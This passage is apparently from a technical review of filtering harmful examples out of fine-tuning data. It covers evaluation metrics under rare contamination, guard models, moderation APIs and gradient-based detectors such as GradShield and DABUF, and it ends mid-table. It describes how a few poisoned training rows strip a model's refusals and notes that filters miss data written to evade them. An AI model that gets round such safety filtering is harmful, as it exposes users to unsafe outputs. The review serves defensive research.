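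Many researchers concluded from this work that AUROC is misleading on imbalanced data. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) disagree in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*. They simulated classifiers on 10,000 examples with different shares of positives and found that AUROC stayed constant, while precision at one point on the ROC curve fell from 0.87 with nine negatives per positive to 0.39 with 99. In their view, AUROC describes the classifier alone, while AUPRC also depends on the particular dataset.

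Both sides have the arithmetic right. Richardson and colleagues have a good point for a provider that receives files with unknown contamination ratios, because recall and the false-positive rate can carry over to a new file, while precision can't. But the full AUROC still gives most of its weight to thresholds that no provider would choose. To address this, they measure only the part of the ROC curve below a 10% false-positive rate, but that limit is too loose for this problem. On the UltraChat mixtures of Pan and colleagues, it would allow about 4,170 false alarms in a search for 65 or 97 harmful examples, so a limit of 1% or 0.1% would be more useful.

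AUROC is independent of λ only when the added benign rows are like the existing ones. Richardson and colleagues tested this on antibody data by adding negatives that were very easy to classify. AUROC rose, but AUPRC didn't change. Similarly, adding 40 obviously harmless rows at the bottom of the six-row file's ranking raises AUROC from 0.875 to 0.99 but leaves average precision at 0.83. A filter can therefore get a high AUROC on a test set padded with film reviews even if it confuses harmful answers with harmless answers on sensitive topics.

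### Comparing scores across contamination ratios

A random ranking has an AUPRC of about λ, the harmful share of the data. On average, a share λ of the top-ranked rows will be harmful, whatever the cutoff. Precision is therefore about λ at every level of recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve is also about λ.

A random detector's AUPRC is about equal to the fraction of harmful examples, which makes AUPRC scores from different sets very hard to compare. A score of 0.30 is three times the random level on a set with 100 harmful examples in 1,000. The same score is about 130 times the random level on the ToxicChat mixture of Pan and colleagues, which has 97 harmful examples in about 41,800.

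Dividing AUPRC by its random level, λ, doesn't remove the effect of imbalance. A perfect filter has an AUPRC of 1 at any ratio, so its score after dividing is 10 at λ = 10% and 1,000 at λ = 0.1%. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the random level, dividing by it and rescaling the score, and none of these removed the effect. Its size depends on the shape of each filter's curve, so no single correction works for all filters.

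The lowest possible score changes with λ as well. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out the AUPRC of the worst possible ranking, which puts every benign row above every harmful one:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − λ) ln(1 − λ) / λ

The lowest possible score is about 0.005 at λ = 1%, 0.05 at 10% and 0.31 at 50%. Deleting benign rows from a test set until it is balanced therefore raises the lowest possible score by about 0.3, even though the filter hasn't changed. At the low ratios that matter most here, the lowest possible score is close to zero, and the random level is a more useful baseline.

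AUPRC remains useful for comparing filters on the same test set. Recall at a stated false-positive rate is better for comparing results across papers, because readers can put both numbers into the precision formula with any harmful fraction λ.

### Fixed removal budgets

Some filters remove a fixed number of the highest-scoring rows instead of everything above a threshold. If a filter removes B rows and the file contains K harmful ones, it can catch at most B or K harmful rows, whichever is smaller. Recall therefore can't exceed B/K, and precision can't exceed K/B.

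With a budget of 100 deletions in the 10,000-row file, even a perfect ranking removes only 100 of the 1,000 harmful rows at λ = 10%, so recall is 10% and 900 harmful rows remain. At λ = 1%, exactly 100 rows are harmful, so precision and recall can both reach 100%. At λ = 0.1%, only 10 rows are harmful, so at least 90 of the deleted rows are benign and precision can't exceed 10%. In a clean file, all 100 deleted rows are benign.

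These limits affect how to read published results. With a budget of 100 examples, Pan and colleagues report a precision of 57% for one guard model on the XSTest-Response mixture. The maximum is about 65%, because the mixture contains only about 65 harmful examples, so 57% is a better result than it first appears. Their reported recall of 86.4% matches 57 out of 66, although they give the number of harmful examples as 65.

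### Uncertainty from few harmful test examples

A recall of 57 out of 66 is also a rough estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% range of 76% to 93%, so the filter might miss anywhere from 7% to 24% of harmful examples. In a file with 1,000 harmful rows, it might leave about 70 to 240 of them.

Small differences between filters are therefore weak evidence that one is better. The best filter in the same comparison found 59 of the 66, with a range of 80% to 95%, which almost entirely overlaps the first range. With 97 harmful examples and a recall near 50%, the range extends about ten percentage points on either side of the measured recall.

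The true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval, which is calculated as if the test examples were a random sample of the harmful examples a filter will encounter in use. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their test examples all come from one kind of source and that real files are likely to be more varied.

More harmful test examples would make the recall estimate more precise, and they don't require a larger mixed file. If a filter scores each row separately against a fixed threshold, researchers can measure its recall on harmful examples alone. With about 400 of them, an estimate of 90% recall would have a margin of error of three percentage points.

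Very low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. If a filter flags none of 1,000 benign test rows, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit). In a file where 0.1% of rows are harmful (λ = 0.1%), a filter with that rate and 90% recall would have a precision of about 23%, even though its precision in the test was perfect.

*Resolving power* (2023), a comparison of evaluation measures, cites work by Brodersen and colleagues (2010) showing that a measured precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one, especially when the sample is small and the classes are very unequal.

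### Missed examples and lost data

A provider may be liable for the model's answers, so it mainly worries about missed harmful examples. A user with an honest dataset mainly worries about false positives, which remove data the user wanted the model to learn from. At λ = 0.1%, the filter in the running example misses one harmful row and deletes 200 benign ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which neither AUROC nor AUPRC measures.

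AUPRC gives little weight to the harmful rows that a filter is most likely to miss. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that swapping two neighbouring rows that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top. In a file with 100 harmful rows, if the top row is benign and the second is harmful, swapping them raises average precision by 0.005. The lowest-ranked harmful row is the most likely to stay in the training data, but moving it up past one benign row raises average precision by at most 0.0001.

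McDermott and colleagues argue that when misses are serious, an evaluation should give the most weight to positives with low scores, however rare positives are. They also show that choosing a model by AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. In one simulation, positives made up 5% of one group and 1% of another, and optimising AUPRC worsened the ranking within the second group. If a fine-tuning file draws on several sources, a filter chosen by AUPRC could likewise improve on the source where harmful rows are most common and miss more of them in the others.

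The false-positive rate has a similar weakness because it averages over all benign rows, and mistakes are rarely spread evenly among them. The ToxicChat mixture includes 127 safe responses to unsafe prompts, which make up 0.3% of its benign rows. A filter that deleted all of them and no other benign rows would have a false-positive rate of only 0.3%. The user would hardly notice, but the provider might, because refusals in the training data partly offset the damage from harmful examples the filter missed. A user such as the firm that teaches staff to spot phishing may have a file that looks mostly suspicious, so a filter that deletes 2% of ordinary data could delete much of what the firm needs.

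## How well do moderation tools and guard models find the harmful fraction?

The best guard models find most harmful examples that pair a plainly dangerous question with a full answer, even when these make up only 65 of about 41,800 rows (λ = 0.16%). They do much worse on harmful exchanges from real users' chats. OpenAI's moderation API ranked both kinds poorly. When Choi and colleagues asked an ordinary chat model to judge each row, the results were worse than deleting rows at random. Nearly all of this evidence concerns guard models from 2024.

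### How a training pair becomes a score

A moderation API is an online service that scores text for several categories of harm, such as hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content. A filter needs one score per row, so someone has to combine the category scores, for example by taking the highest. A row with 0.02 for hate, 0.71 for violence and 0.05 for self-harm would then score 0.71. *DATE-LM* joins the prompt and the response into one text and uses the OpenAI Moderation API's confidence that this text is unsafe.

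A guard model is a language model that has learned to answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe" when it receives a conversation and a list of forbidden content. The label alone would split the file into two groups. To get a finer score, researchers use the probability that the model assigns to the unsafe label before it writes anything:

score = p("unsafe" | instructions, prompt, response)

When rows are ranked by their probability of being unsafe, a row with a probability of 0.97 ranks above one with 0.60, although both would get the label "unsafe". *DATE-LM* scores four guard models this way: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's AEGIS-Defensive.

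The third option is to ask an ordinary chat model a question about each row. If the model can only answer yes or no, every row gets a score of 1 or 0, and the provider has no threshold to adjust. Asking for a rating, or using the probability the model assigns to "yes", gives a finer ranking.

All of these tools score a row by its content rather than by what training on it would do to a particular model, so they give it the same score whether the provider plans to fine-tune Llama or Qwen. They need no examples of the harm in the file, which helps a provider that doesn't know what to look for.

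### Judging the prompt, the response or both

The same row can get very different scores depending on which part the tool reads. Suppose the prompt asks how to get into a neighbour's bank account. A tool that reads only the prompt gives the row the same score whether the response lists the steps or refuses. A tool that reads only the response can recognise the refusal, but it misses harm that depends on the question. For example, "About twice that amount, and nobody will taste it" is harmless in reply to a question about vanilla essence but harmful in reply to one about rat poison.

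Fine-tuning teaches the model to produce the response in the context of the prompt, so a filter should judge the two together. It shouldn't remove a refusal to a harmful prompt, because refusals partly offset any harmful examples left in the file.

A filter that judges only prompts would remove many safe answers from the mixtures of Pan and colleagues. Their ToxicChat mixture contains 97 unsafe pairs and 127 pairs in which an unsafe prompt gets a safe answer. A perfect judge of prompts would flag all 224, for a precision of 43%. In their XSTest-Response mixture, with 65 unsafe pairs and 121 safe answers to unsafe prompts, precision would be 35%.

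Guard models that read both the prompt and the response mostly avoid mistaking refusals for harmful data. *DATE-LM* tests every tool with and without 66 to 121 refusals in the file. Adding the refusals lowered WildGuard's average AUPRC only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and Llama Guard 3's from 78.2% to 76.6%. Most methods that compare rows with known harmful examples dropped far more. The largest drop for a guard model on any one dataset was ShieldGemma's, from 66.4% to 55.2% on JailbreakBench, a collection of direct harmful requests.

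GradSafe, which scores a text by the gradients it produces, has exactly the same AUPRC with and without refusals on all three datasets, and so does AEGIS-Defensive on two of them. These matches look odd because a refusal that ranks above even one harmful row lowers AUPRC. Both tools rank many ordinary rows above harmful ones, so they would probably rank some refusals above harmful rows too. The scores may not have been recalculated.

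### Two contests with rare harmful examples

Pan and colleagues had each tool rank every row of their two mixtures. *DATE-LM*, whose lead authors include Pan, repeats the test with about a quarter of the benign data and adds more guard models. The table gives AUPRC for both studies, with refusals in the benign data.

| | ToxicChat, 41,573 UltraChat rows | ToxicChat, 10,000 rows | XSTest-Response, 41,573 rows | XSTest-Response, 10,000 rows | JailbreakBench, 10,000 rows |
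|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 97 | 97 | 65 | 66 | 70 |
| λ (AUPRC of a random ranking) | 0.23% | 0.95% | 0.16% | 0.65% | 0.69% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 11.7% | 21.4% | 11.8% | 35.8% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 30.3% | 42.3% | 82.5% | 91.0% | 96.6% |
| WildGuard | 44.5% | 55.1% | 85.9% | 92.8% | 97.2% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | – | 16.5% | – | 73.1% | 55.2% |
| AEGIS-Defensive | – | 37.6% | – | 27.4% | 29.4% |
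| GradSafe | 30.7% | 34.7% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 80.2% |
| Gradient method of Pan and colleagues, best version | 52.0% | – | 74.1% | – | – |

Even the lowest score in the first column is about 50 times the random level, so the moderation API does rank harmful rows towards the top, but many benign rows are ranked there too. With an AUPRC of 11.7%, if a reader works down the list and stops at a harmful row, on average about one in nine of the rows read so far will be harmful. With WildGuard on XSTest-Response, it would be about six in seven.

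The top 100 rows show the same pattern. The best filter found about 90% of the harmful examples on XSTest-Response but only around 50% on ToxicChat, which leaves nearly 50 harmful examples in the file.

WildGuard is the best guard model in all five columns, but its lead on XSTest-Response may be inflated. That dataset comes from the same paper as WildGuard, so its labels probably follow the definition of harm that WildGuard learned. The effect can't be large, because Llama Guard 3, which comes from a different developer, scored only two to three points lower on the dataset.

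Guard models' scores often differ more from each other than from the API's. On ToxicChat, the API beat ShieldGemma. On JailbreakBench, WildGuard's score was more than three times that of AEGIS-Defensive. A provider therefore can't assume that one guard model will work well because another did.

All eight scores that appear in both contests are lower in the larger file, as expected from the precision formula when the benign data quadruples and the number of harmful examples stays about the same. On XSTest-Response, the API had the weakest ranking and lost the most, falling from 35.8% to 11.8%, while WildGuard fell only from 92.8% to 85.9%. Quadrupling the benign rows cuts precision to roughly a quarter if most of the rows ranked above a harmful example are already benign, but hardly changes it if almost none are. Other differences between the contests, such as the number of refusals in the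 ToxicChat files, may also have contributed.

The gradient method of Pan and colleagues beat WildGuard by 7.5 points on ToxicChat but lost to it by 11.8 points on XSTest-Response. The comparison slightly favours the gradient method, which scores each row by its similarity to a small set of known unsafe examples. Those examples came from the same source as the harmful rows in the file, and the guard models received no such examples. A provider could reproduce this advantage only if it already had examples of the harm in the user's data.

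Pan and colleagues have since revised and retitled the paper. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, a poster at ICML 2026, presents a method that reduces the influence of neutral words in the unsafe examples. According to its abstract, the method finds jailbreaks and gender bias better than the leading existing methods, most of which are moderation classifiers. That claim is broader than the earlier results, in which two guard models beat the gradient method on XSTest-Response.

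### Why real user traffic is harder

Rarity doesn't explain the poor scores on ToxicChat. WildGuard's AUPRC was almost twice as high on the XSTest-Response mixture, which has fewer harmful examples and a lower λ. Refusals don't explain the poor scores either, because removing them raised WildGuard's score on the smaller ToxicChat mixture by less than one point, to 56.0%.

The harmful rows themselves are a more likely explanation. In an unsafe example printed in *DATE-LM*, the user asks how to make people believe that the Rwandan genocide never happened, and the response sets out a disinformation campaign in steps. The request or the response alone is enough to raise suspicion. ToxicChat consists of real user messages to a chatbot, in which harm can be mild, buried in a long role-play or dependent on slang. Human labellers have to decide which of these messages count as harmful, and a guard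 model that has learned a different standard will be marked wrong even when its classification is reasonable.

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard model called LR-Guard. The researchers trained three versions of it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a different safety dataset. They then measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on harmful prompts from all three datasets.

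| Training data for LR-Guard | F1 on AEGIS 2.0 | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 88.0% | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | 83.7% |

Training on ToxicChat raised the ToxicChat score by more than 13 points with the same base model. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from a mismatch between the guard model's training data and the data it has to classify. ToxicChat-T5-Large, an older classifier trained specifically for this dataset, scored 82.2%, close to the best version of LR-Guard.

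A provider that regularly receives one kind of file, such as customer-service chats, could label a sample and train a guard model on it. It would probably need to keep a general guard model as well, because the version trained on ToxicChat did 15 points worse on WildGuardMix than the version trained on WildGuardMix. These results cover only prompts, so they don't show how much such training would help with complete training pairs.

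Some harmful rows fit none of the tool's categories. The retitled paper by Pan and colleagues describes this as a general limit of moderation classifiers. In its gender-bias task, for example, a biased reference letter might contain nothing hateful, sexual or violent, so a tool with only those categories is unlikely to give it a high score. The same limit may explain the API's 18.5% on JailbreakBench, since calmly written instructions for fraud also contain no violent or hateful language.

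These scores also apply only when nobody has tried to hide the harmful examples. Moderation tools and guard models have lower recall on data written to evade them.

### Asking a general model to judge the data

Instead of using specialised tools, a provider could ask a chat model whether each row is safe to train on. Choi and colleagues tested this as a baseline for their own filter. They asked, "Is the following data sample harmful to use for fine-tuning?", allowed only a yes or no answer, and deleted every row that got a yes. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the rest. A second baseline deleted rows at random.

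| λ | Harmful examples of 3,000 | Harmfulness score, no filter | After asking the model | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | 35.2% | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| 15% | 450 | 37.3% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| 20% | 600 | 39.4% | 37.9% | 37.6% |
| 25% | 750 | 39.9% | 40.6% | 37.9% |
| 30% | 900 | 40.9% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

Asking the model lowered the harmfulness score by 0.7 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for random deletion. Random deletion did better at four of the five ratios, though at 20% the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Random deletion also did better on the HH-RLHF dialogues, where the score was 18.7% without a filter, 17.6% after asking the model and 16.3% after random deletion.

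This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the random baseline deleted as many rows as the filter of Choi and colleagues, which may be more than the yes-or-no question deleted. Fewer rows mean fewer training steps, and that alone can reduce the damage. The detection results avoid this problem, and there too Choi and colleagues found that the prompted model did worse than random. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC depends only on recall r and the false-positive rate f:

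AUROC = 1/2 + (r − f)/2

A value below one half means that the model said yes to a larger share of the benign rows than of the harmful ones.

The poor result may be partly due to the question's wording. "Harmful to use for fine-tuning" could refer to bad spelling or wrong facts as well as dangerous content. Filtering with Vicuna-7B and the same question removed most of the dataset, so Choi and colleagues didn't report a fine-tuning result for it. Both models are also small and date from 2023, and BeaverTails is a hard test because its benign rows cover similar topics to its harmful ones. The result is a good reason to test a prompt on labelled rows before relying on it, but it is weak evidence of how a much stronger model would do with a detailed written policy.

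Xiao (2026) compared ways of finding the examples behind a harmful behaviour in preference data, where each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. A method based on the model's internal activations did better than language models acting as judges. Filtering out 30,000 examples with this method cut the rate of harmful responses by 62%, to 2.9%. Judging preference data is harder than spotting a dangerous answer, because the damage depends on which response is marked as preferred.

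### Guard models since 2025

Newer guard models have features that could help with training data. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in 2025, has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, so a provider could delete the unsafe rows and send the controversial ones to a reviewer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from the same year, applies a policy that its operator writes, which could state that refusals to harmful prompts are acceptable. Neither contest includes these two models or Llama Guard 4, which Meta also released in 2025, so the contest scores don't show whether newer models rank rare harmful rows any better.

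Results on standard benchmarks are a poor substitute, because F1 depends on the share of harmful examples in the test. A guard model with 84% precision and 84% recall has an F1 of 84%, about what LR-Guard scores on ToxicChat after training on that dataset. Because its precision and recall are equal, it makes as many false alarms as misses. In a test with 500 harmful and 500 benign examples, that means 80 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 16%. In a test with 100 harmful and 900 benign examples, it means 16 false alarms, a rate of 1.8%.

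Guard models with the same F1 can have very different precision on a real file. Pan and colleagues' ToxicChat mixture has 97 harmful examples and 41,700 benign ones. A guard model with 84% recall would find about 81 of the harmful examples. With a false-positive rate of 16%, it would also flag about 6,700 benign examples, for a precision of 1.2%. With a false-positive rate of 1.8%, it would flag about 740 benign examples, for a precision of 10%.

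Both false-positive rates are probably higher than a provider would see on ordinary instruction data, because benchmarks for guard models often include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while most rows in a fine-tuning file are about nothing sensitive. The guard model that Pan and colleagues used for screening had a rate below 0.5%, or fewer than 200 false alarms. If a model with 200 false alarms also found half of the 97 ToxicChat examples, about one flag in five would be correct. A person could check that many rows, but UltraChat's conversations are mild and machine-written, so the false-positive rate may be higher on customers' data. A provider can measure the rate for its own customers by running the guard model on a few thousand rows that people have already checked and counting how many harmless ones it flags.

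## How well do gradient scores find the harmful fraction?

Filtering with a gradient score can protect a model almost completely when the harmful examples are explicit and fairly common. With 100 harmful examples in a file of 1,100 (λ = 9.1%), filtering with one such score, GradShield, cut the attack success rate from 98% to 1%. But when harmful examples made up less than 1% of the data, other gradient scores ranked them less accurately than the best guard models did, and often ranked refusals as high as harmful examples. Researchers also disagree about whether gradient scores measure an example's real effect on a large model.

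### Why a gradient predicts an effect on safety

The gradient of the loss on a training example x, written ∇L(x), is a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Plain gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights, θ, a small step in the opposite direction:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(x)

Here η is the learning rate. Now let S be a number that is high when the model refuses harmful requests and low when it complies. Its gradient, ∇S, is the direction in which S rises fastest. For a small step, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in S as the dot product of the step and ∇S (multiply the matching numbers and add the results):

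change in S ≈ −η ∇L(x) · ∇S

If ∇L(x) · ∇S is positive, training on x lowers safety. The dot product can therefore be used to score rows, with higher scores for more damaging ones. A provider computes ∇S once and ∇L once per row, which takes far less compute than training a separate model without each row.

Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇S is (3, 1) and η is 0.1. A training step on a harmful answer with the gradient (2, −1) moves the weights by (−0.2, 0.1), so S changes by 3 × (−0.2) + 1 × 0.1 = −0.5. The table shows three other cases.

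| Row | ∇L | Dot product with ∇S | Change in S | Cosine similarity to ∇S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | (2, −1) | 5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary summary | (−0.5, 2) | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Refusal | (−1, −1) | −4 | +0.4 | −0.89 |
| Benign row in an odd format | (−2, 12) | 6 | −0.6 | 0.16 |

The odd benign row has a very long gradient because the model predicts its text badly. The row gets the highest dot product even though its gradient points mostly in another direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients and ranks the harmful answer first.

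The odd row would lower S the most in a single step, so the dot product is the better estimate of damage. Cosine similarity is probably better for finding harmful examples, because it compares only directions and isn't affected by how surprising a row is.

### The GradShield score

The attack success rate can't serve as S, because it counts yes-or-no outcomes and has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues replace it with a quantity that the model computes at the start of its reply to a harmful prompt:

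S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. "I" is a typical opening of a refusal, and "Sure" of a compliant answer. If "I" has a probability of 90% and "Sure" has 0.1%, S is ln(900), or 6.8. If they are equally likely, S is zero.

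The GradShield score of a training example is then

score(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

where g is the rescaling that an optimiser such as Adam applies to a gradient before each step. Both gradients come from the model as it was before fine-tuning, and ∇S comes from a single harmful probing prompt.

A positive score means that the example is harmful. The formula uses the loss gradient, which is consistent with the explanation next to the theorem that an example is harmful if its update points away from the gradient of safety. The paper's introduction could suggest the opposite sign, because it describes the first part of the product as a gradient update, which includes a minus sign.

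Hu and colleagues justify the score as an approximation to leave-one-out, which compares training with and without one example:

exact value of x = expected safety without x − expected safety with x

They prove that this value equals η times the average dot product over the models that occur during fine-tuning, plus an error of order nη², where n is the number of steps. The proof assumes that S is differentiable in the weights, that g is bounded, and that η is constant and small. It covers one epoch with a batch size of one, and they claim that the result extends to other settings.

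The proof compares two runs that use the same rows in the same order, except that one also includes x. The runs are identical until x appears. The step on x then changes S by −η times the dot product. After that, the two sets of weights differ by an amount of order η, so the effect of each later step differs by order η². The error term is the sum of at most n such differences.

The error is small next to the main term only if the number of steps, n, times the learning rate, η, is small. Training on 1,100 rows for three epochs in batches of eight takes about 412 steps, so at the paper's learning rate of 0.0001, n times η is about 0.04. That is small, but the theorem leaves out constants that depend on how quickly the gradients change, and these could be large. Refusals can also collapse within the first 15 steps, so gradients taken at the start may apply to little of the run.

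The practical score also uses one model and one prompt instead of the theorem's averages over models and prompts. Hu and colleagues checked the choice of prompt on 500 training examples from five datasets. Scores from one probing prompt correlated at 0.92 with the average from nine others, so a single prompt seems to be enough.

Gradient scores computed on the starting model are probably a better filter than the exact leave-one-out values they approximate. Suppose a file has 100 similar harmful rows. Deleting one leaves 99, which are still enough to eliminate most refusals, so every row's exact leave-one-out value is close to zero. The starting model still refuses harmful requests, so each of the 100 rows gets a high score on that model.

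The method requires a starting model that refuses reliably. When Hu and colleagues computed scores with models they had already fine-tuned on harmful data, the scores no longer separated harmful rows from benign ones, and models trained on the filtered files became harmful. Scores from models fine-tuned only on benign data still worked.

### GradShield's results with explicit harm

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 SAMSum dialogues mixed with 100 harmful examples. They compared GradShield with two content filters, OpenAI's moderation API and Llama Guard, and with four other defences. SafeInstr adds 100 safety examples to the training data, and BackdoorAlign adds 11 with a special prefix. Safe LoRA adjusts the weights after training, and SEAL learns which training data to select. They measured summary quality with ROUGE-F1, which scores word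 overlap with reference summaries.

| Defence | Summary quality, LAT-Harmful | ASR, LAT-Harmful | Average rating (1 to 5), LAT-Harmful | ASR, red-teaming data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.34 | 4% | 1.16 | 4% |
| None | 0.53 | 98% | 4.96 | 16% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.54 | 75% | 3.86 | 21% |
| Llama Guard | 0.52 | 7% | 1.21 | 11% |
| SafeInstr | 0.52 | 93% | 4.85 | 0% |
| BackdoorAlign | 0.53 | 84% | 4.44 | 2% |
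| Safe LoRA | 0.52 | 99% | 4.97 | 18% |
| SEAL | 0.52 | 98% | 4.97 | 15% |
| GradShield | 0.53 | 1% | 1.04 | 6% |

With LAT-Harmful, GradShield returned the model to about its original level of safety without reducing summary quality, and Llama Guard came close. Each rate comes from 100 test questions, so a gap as large as 1% versus 7% would arise by chance about once in 15 tries even if the two filtered models were equally safe. This is strong evidence that GradShield works on this file, but weak evidence that it works better than a guard model. GradShield's advantage is clearer on examples with no openly harmful content.

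With the red-teaming data, both defences that add safety examples had a lower ASR than GradShield. But the undefended ASR was only 16%, so most differences between defences on this data are small.

GradShield also worked with other tasks. In each row below, the file has 1,000 task examples and 100 from LAT-Harmful.

| Task | ASR, no defence | ASR, OpenAI Moderation | ASR, GradShield | Task accuracy, no defence | Task accuracy, GradShield |
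|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 99% | 87% | 5% | 92% | 91% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 97% | 52% | 0% | 83% | 87% |
| Easier science questions (ARC) | 96% | 98% | 4% | 97% | 94% |
| Harder science questions (ARC) | 99% | 91% | 5% | 81% | 79% |

Accuracy rose or fell by one to four points, which is within the noise for 100 test cases. This comparison leaves out Llama Guard, the strongest alternative to GradShield on LAT-Harmful. On dialogue summaries, GradShield also cut the ASR from 96–99% to 0% or 1% on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

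The choice of "Sure" could have made the score depend too much on wording. Hu and colleagues tested this by making every harmful response begin with "I". The attack success rate was 100% without a defence and 7% with GradShield, so the score depends on more than the first word of the training example.

Scoring a file takes about as long as one training epoch, because the provider has to compute a separate gradient for each row. The paper reports a 25% overhead for a four-epoch job, but that figure leaves out a second fine-tuning run. The provider first fine-tunes on the whole file. If the resulting model fails a safety test, the provider scores the rows and fine-tunes again. A contaminated four-epoch job would take at least nine epochs of computing in total, while a clean file would add only the safety test to the usual four epochs.

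All these files have at least 100 harmful examples, and the lowest contamination ratio is about 9%, so the experiments don't show how GradShield would perform with ten harmful rows in 10,000. A row's score depends on the starting model and not on the rest of the file, so recall and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold should be similar at lower ratios. But GradShield sets its threshold from the file's own scores, and the paper measures the safety of the retrained model without reporting either rate, so readers can't work out GradShield's precision when harmful rows are rare.

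### Similarity to confirmed harmful examples

Another approach replaces ∇S with the gradients of examples already known to be harmful. Pan and colleagues call their version DABUF (data-attribution-based unsafe training data detection and filtering). Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour.

The confirmed examples are rows that Llama Guard 3 flagged and people then checked. The provider fine-tunes the model on the whole file, then computes the gradient of the loss for the confirmed examples together and for each training row. The score is

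score(x) = η cos(∇L(confirmed examples), ∇L(x))

The factor η is the average learning rate and doesn't affect the ranking. The method saves memory by using LoRA and compressing each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that approximately preserves the angles between gradients.

This search can find harmful rows that the guard model ranked low, provided they resemble rows that it flagged. If the guard model misses a whole category of harm, DABUF needs confirmed examples of that category from another source, such as user reports. With as few as 20 confirmed examples, DABUF had a higher AUPRC than the best guard model on the ToxicChat mixture, and more examples raised DABUF's AUPRC further.

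Using the model's own harmful answers as the comparison worked much worse than using confirmed examples, even though those answers are the behaviour the provider wants to explain. On the ToxicChat mixture, AUPRC for Llama-3-8B was 4.7% with the model's answers and 52.0% with confirmed examples. On the XSTest-Response mixture, the figures were 35.4% and 74.1%.

Pan and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The gradient of a response is the sum of its tokens' gradients, and most tokens in a long harmful answer are ordinary words. Suppose every token's gradient has length 1, five dangerous tokens all point in the same direction, and the rest point in unrelated directions. In a response of 100 tokens, the cosine similarity between the total gradient and the dangerous direction is 5/√(25 + 95), or 0.46. In a response of 1,000 tokens with the same five dangerous tokens, it falls to 0.16.

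The paper tested this by comparing examples against the gradient of one word at a time. Words such as "and", "the" and "on" gave AUPRC scores of 4% to 7% on XSTest-Response, while "poison", "commit" and "weapon" gave 13% to 27%. Combining the most useful token gradients improved detection at first, but adding weaker ones eventually made it worse.

Dilution is probably only part of the explanation, because the confirmed examples are also full of ordinary words. A second cause may be that a model already predicts its own answers well. If answers are random samples from a model, the gradients of their loss on that model average exactly zero. The gradient of any single answer is then mostly noise, whereas the gradient of a confirmed example consistently pushes the model towards text it hasn't fully learned.

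Like other filters, these scores can fail against someone who prepares data to evade them, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

### Gradients from the prompt alone

In *GradSafe*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) score a prompt without using its response. They pair each prompt with the one-word response "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss on that word. They conjecture that harmful prompts produce similar gradients in certain parameters, which they call safety-critical, and that harmless prompts don't.

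To find those parts, the method takes two harmful and two harmless reference prompts and splits each gradient matrix into rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices in Llama-2-7B. For each slice, it computes the cosine similarity between each prompt's gradient and the average gradient of the harmful prompts. It keeps the slice if the average similarity is more than 1 higher for the harmful prompts than for the harmless ones. This is a strict test because cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and only about 200,000 slices pass. A new prompt's score is its average cosine similarity over those slices, and a score above 0.25 counts as unsafe.

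GradSafe uses four reference prompts and no extra training. On prompts from ToxicChat, it had an AUPRC of 75.5%, compared with 63.5% for the original Llama Guard. On XSTest, the scores were 93.6% and 88.9%.

However, finding harmful prompts is a different task from finding harmful training pairs. Xie and colleagues suggest screening fine-tuning data with GradSafe, but it always replaces the response with "Sure", so like any tool that uses only the prompt, it would also flag harmful prompts paired with refusals. This makes its identical scores with and without refusals in *DATE-LM* even harder to explain.

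### Gradient scores against guard models

*DATE-LM* compares five gradient scores with guard models on the same three files. Each file contains 66 to 97 harmful examples and 10,000 ordinary ones. The gradient scores also use 10 to 30 separate harmful examples for comparison. The benchmark has a homogeneous setting, which has no refusals, and a heterogeneous setting, which includes them.

Two of the scores are the plain dot product and cosine similarity of gradients. LESS also uses cosine similarity, but first adjusts the gradients for the optimiser and compresses them, much as DABUF does. DataInf and EK-FAC add an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The table shows AUPRC averaged over the three files, and computing time on an A6000 GPU.

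| Method | Model | AUPRC without refusals | AUPRC with refusals | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | Pythia-1B | 52.2% | 32.6% | 0.5 |
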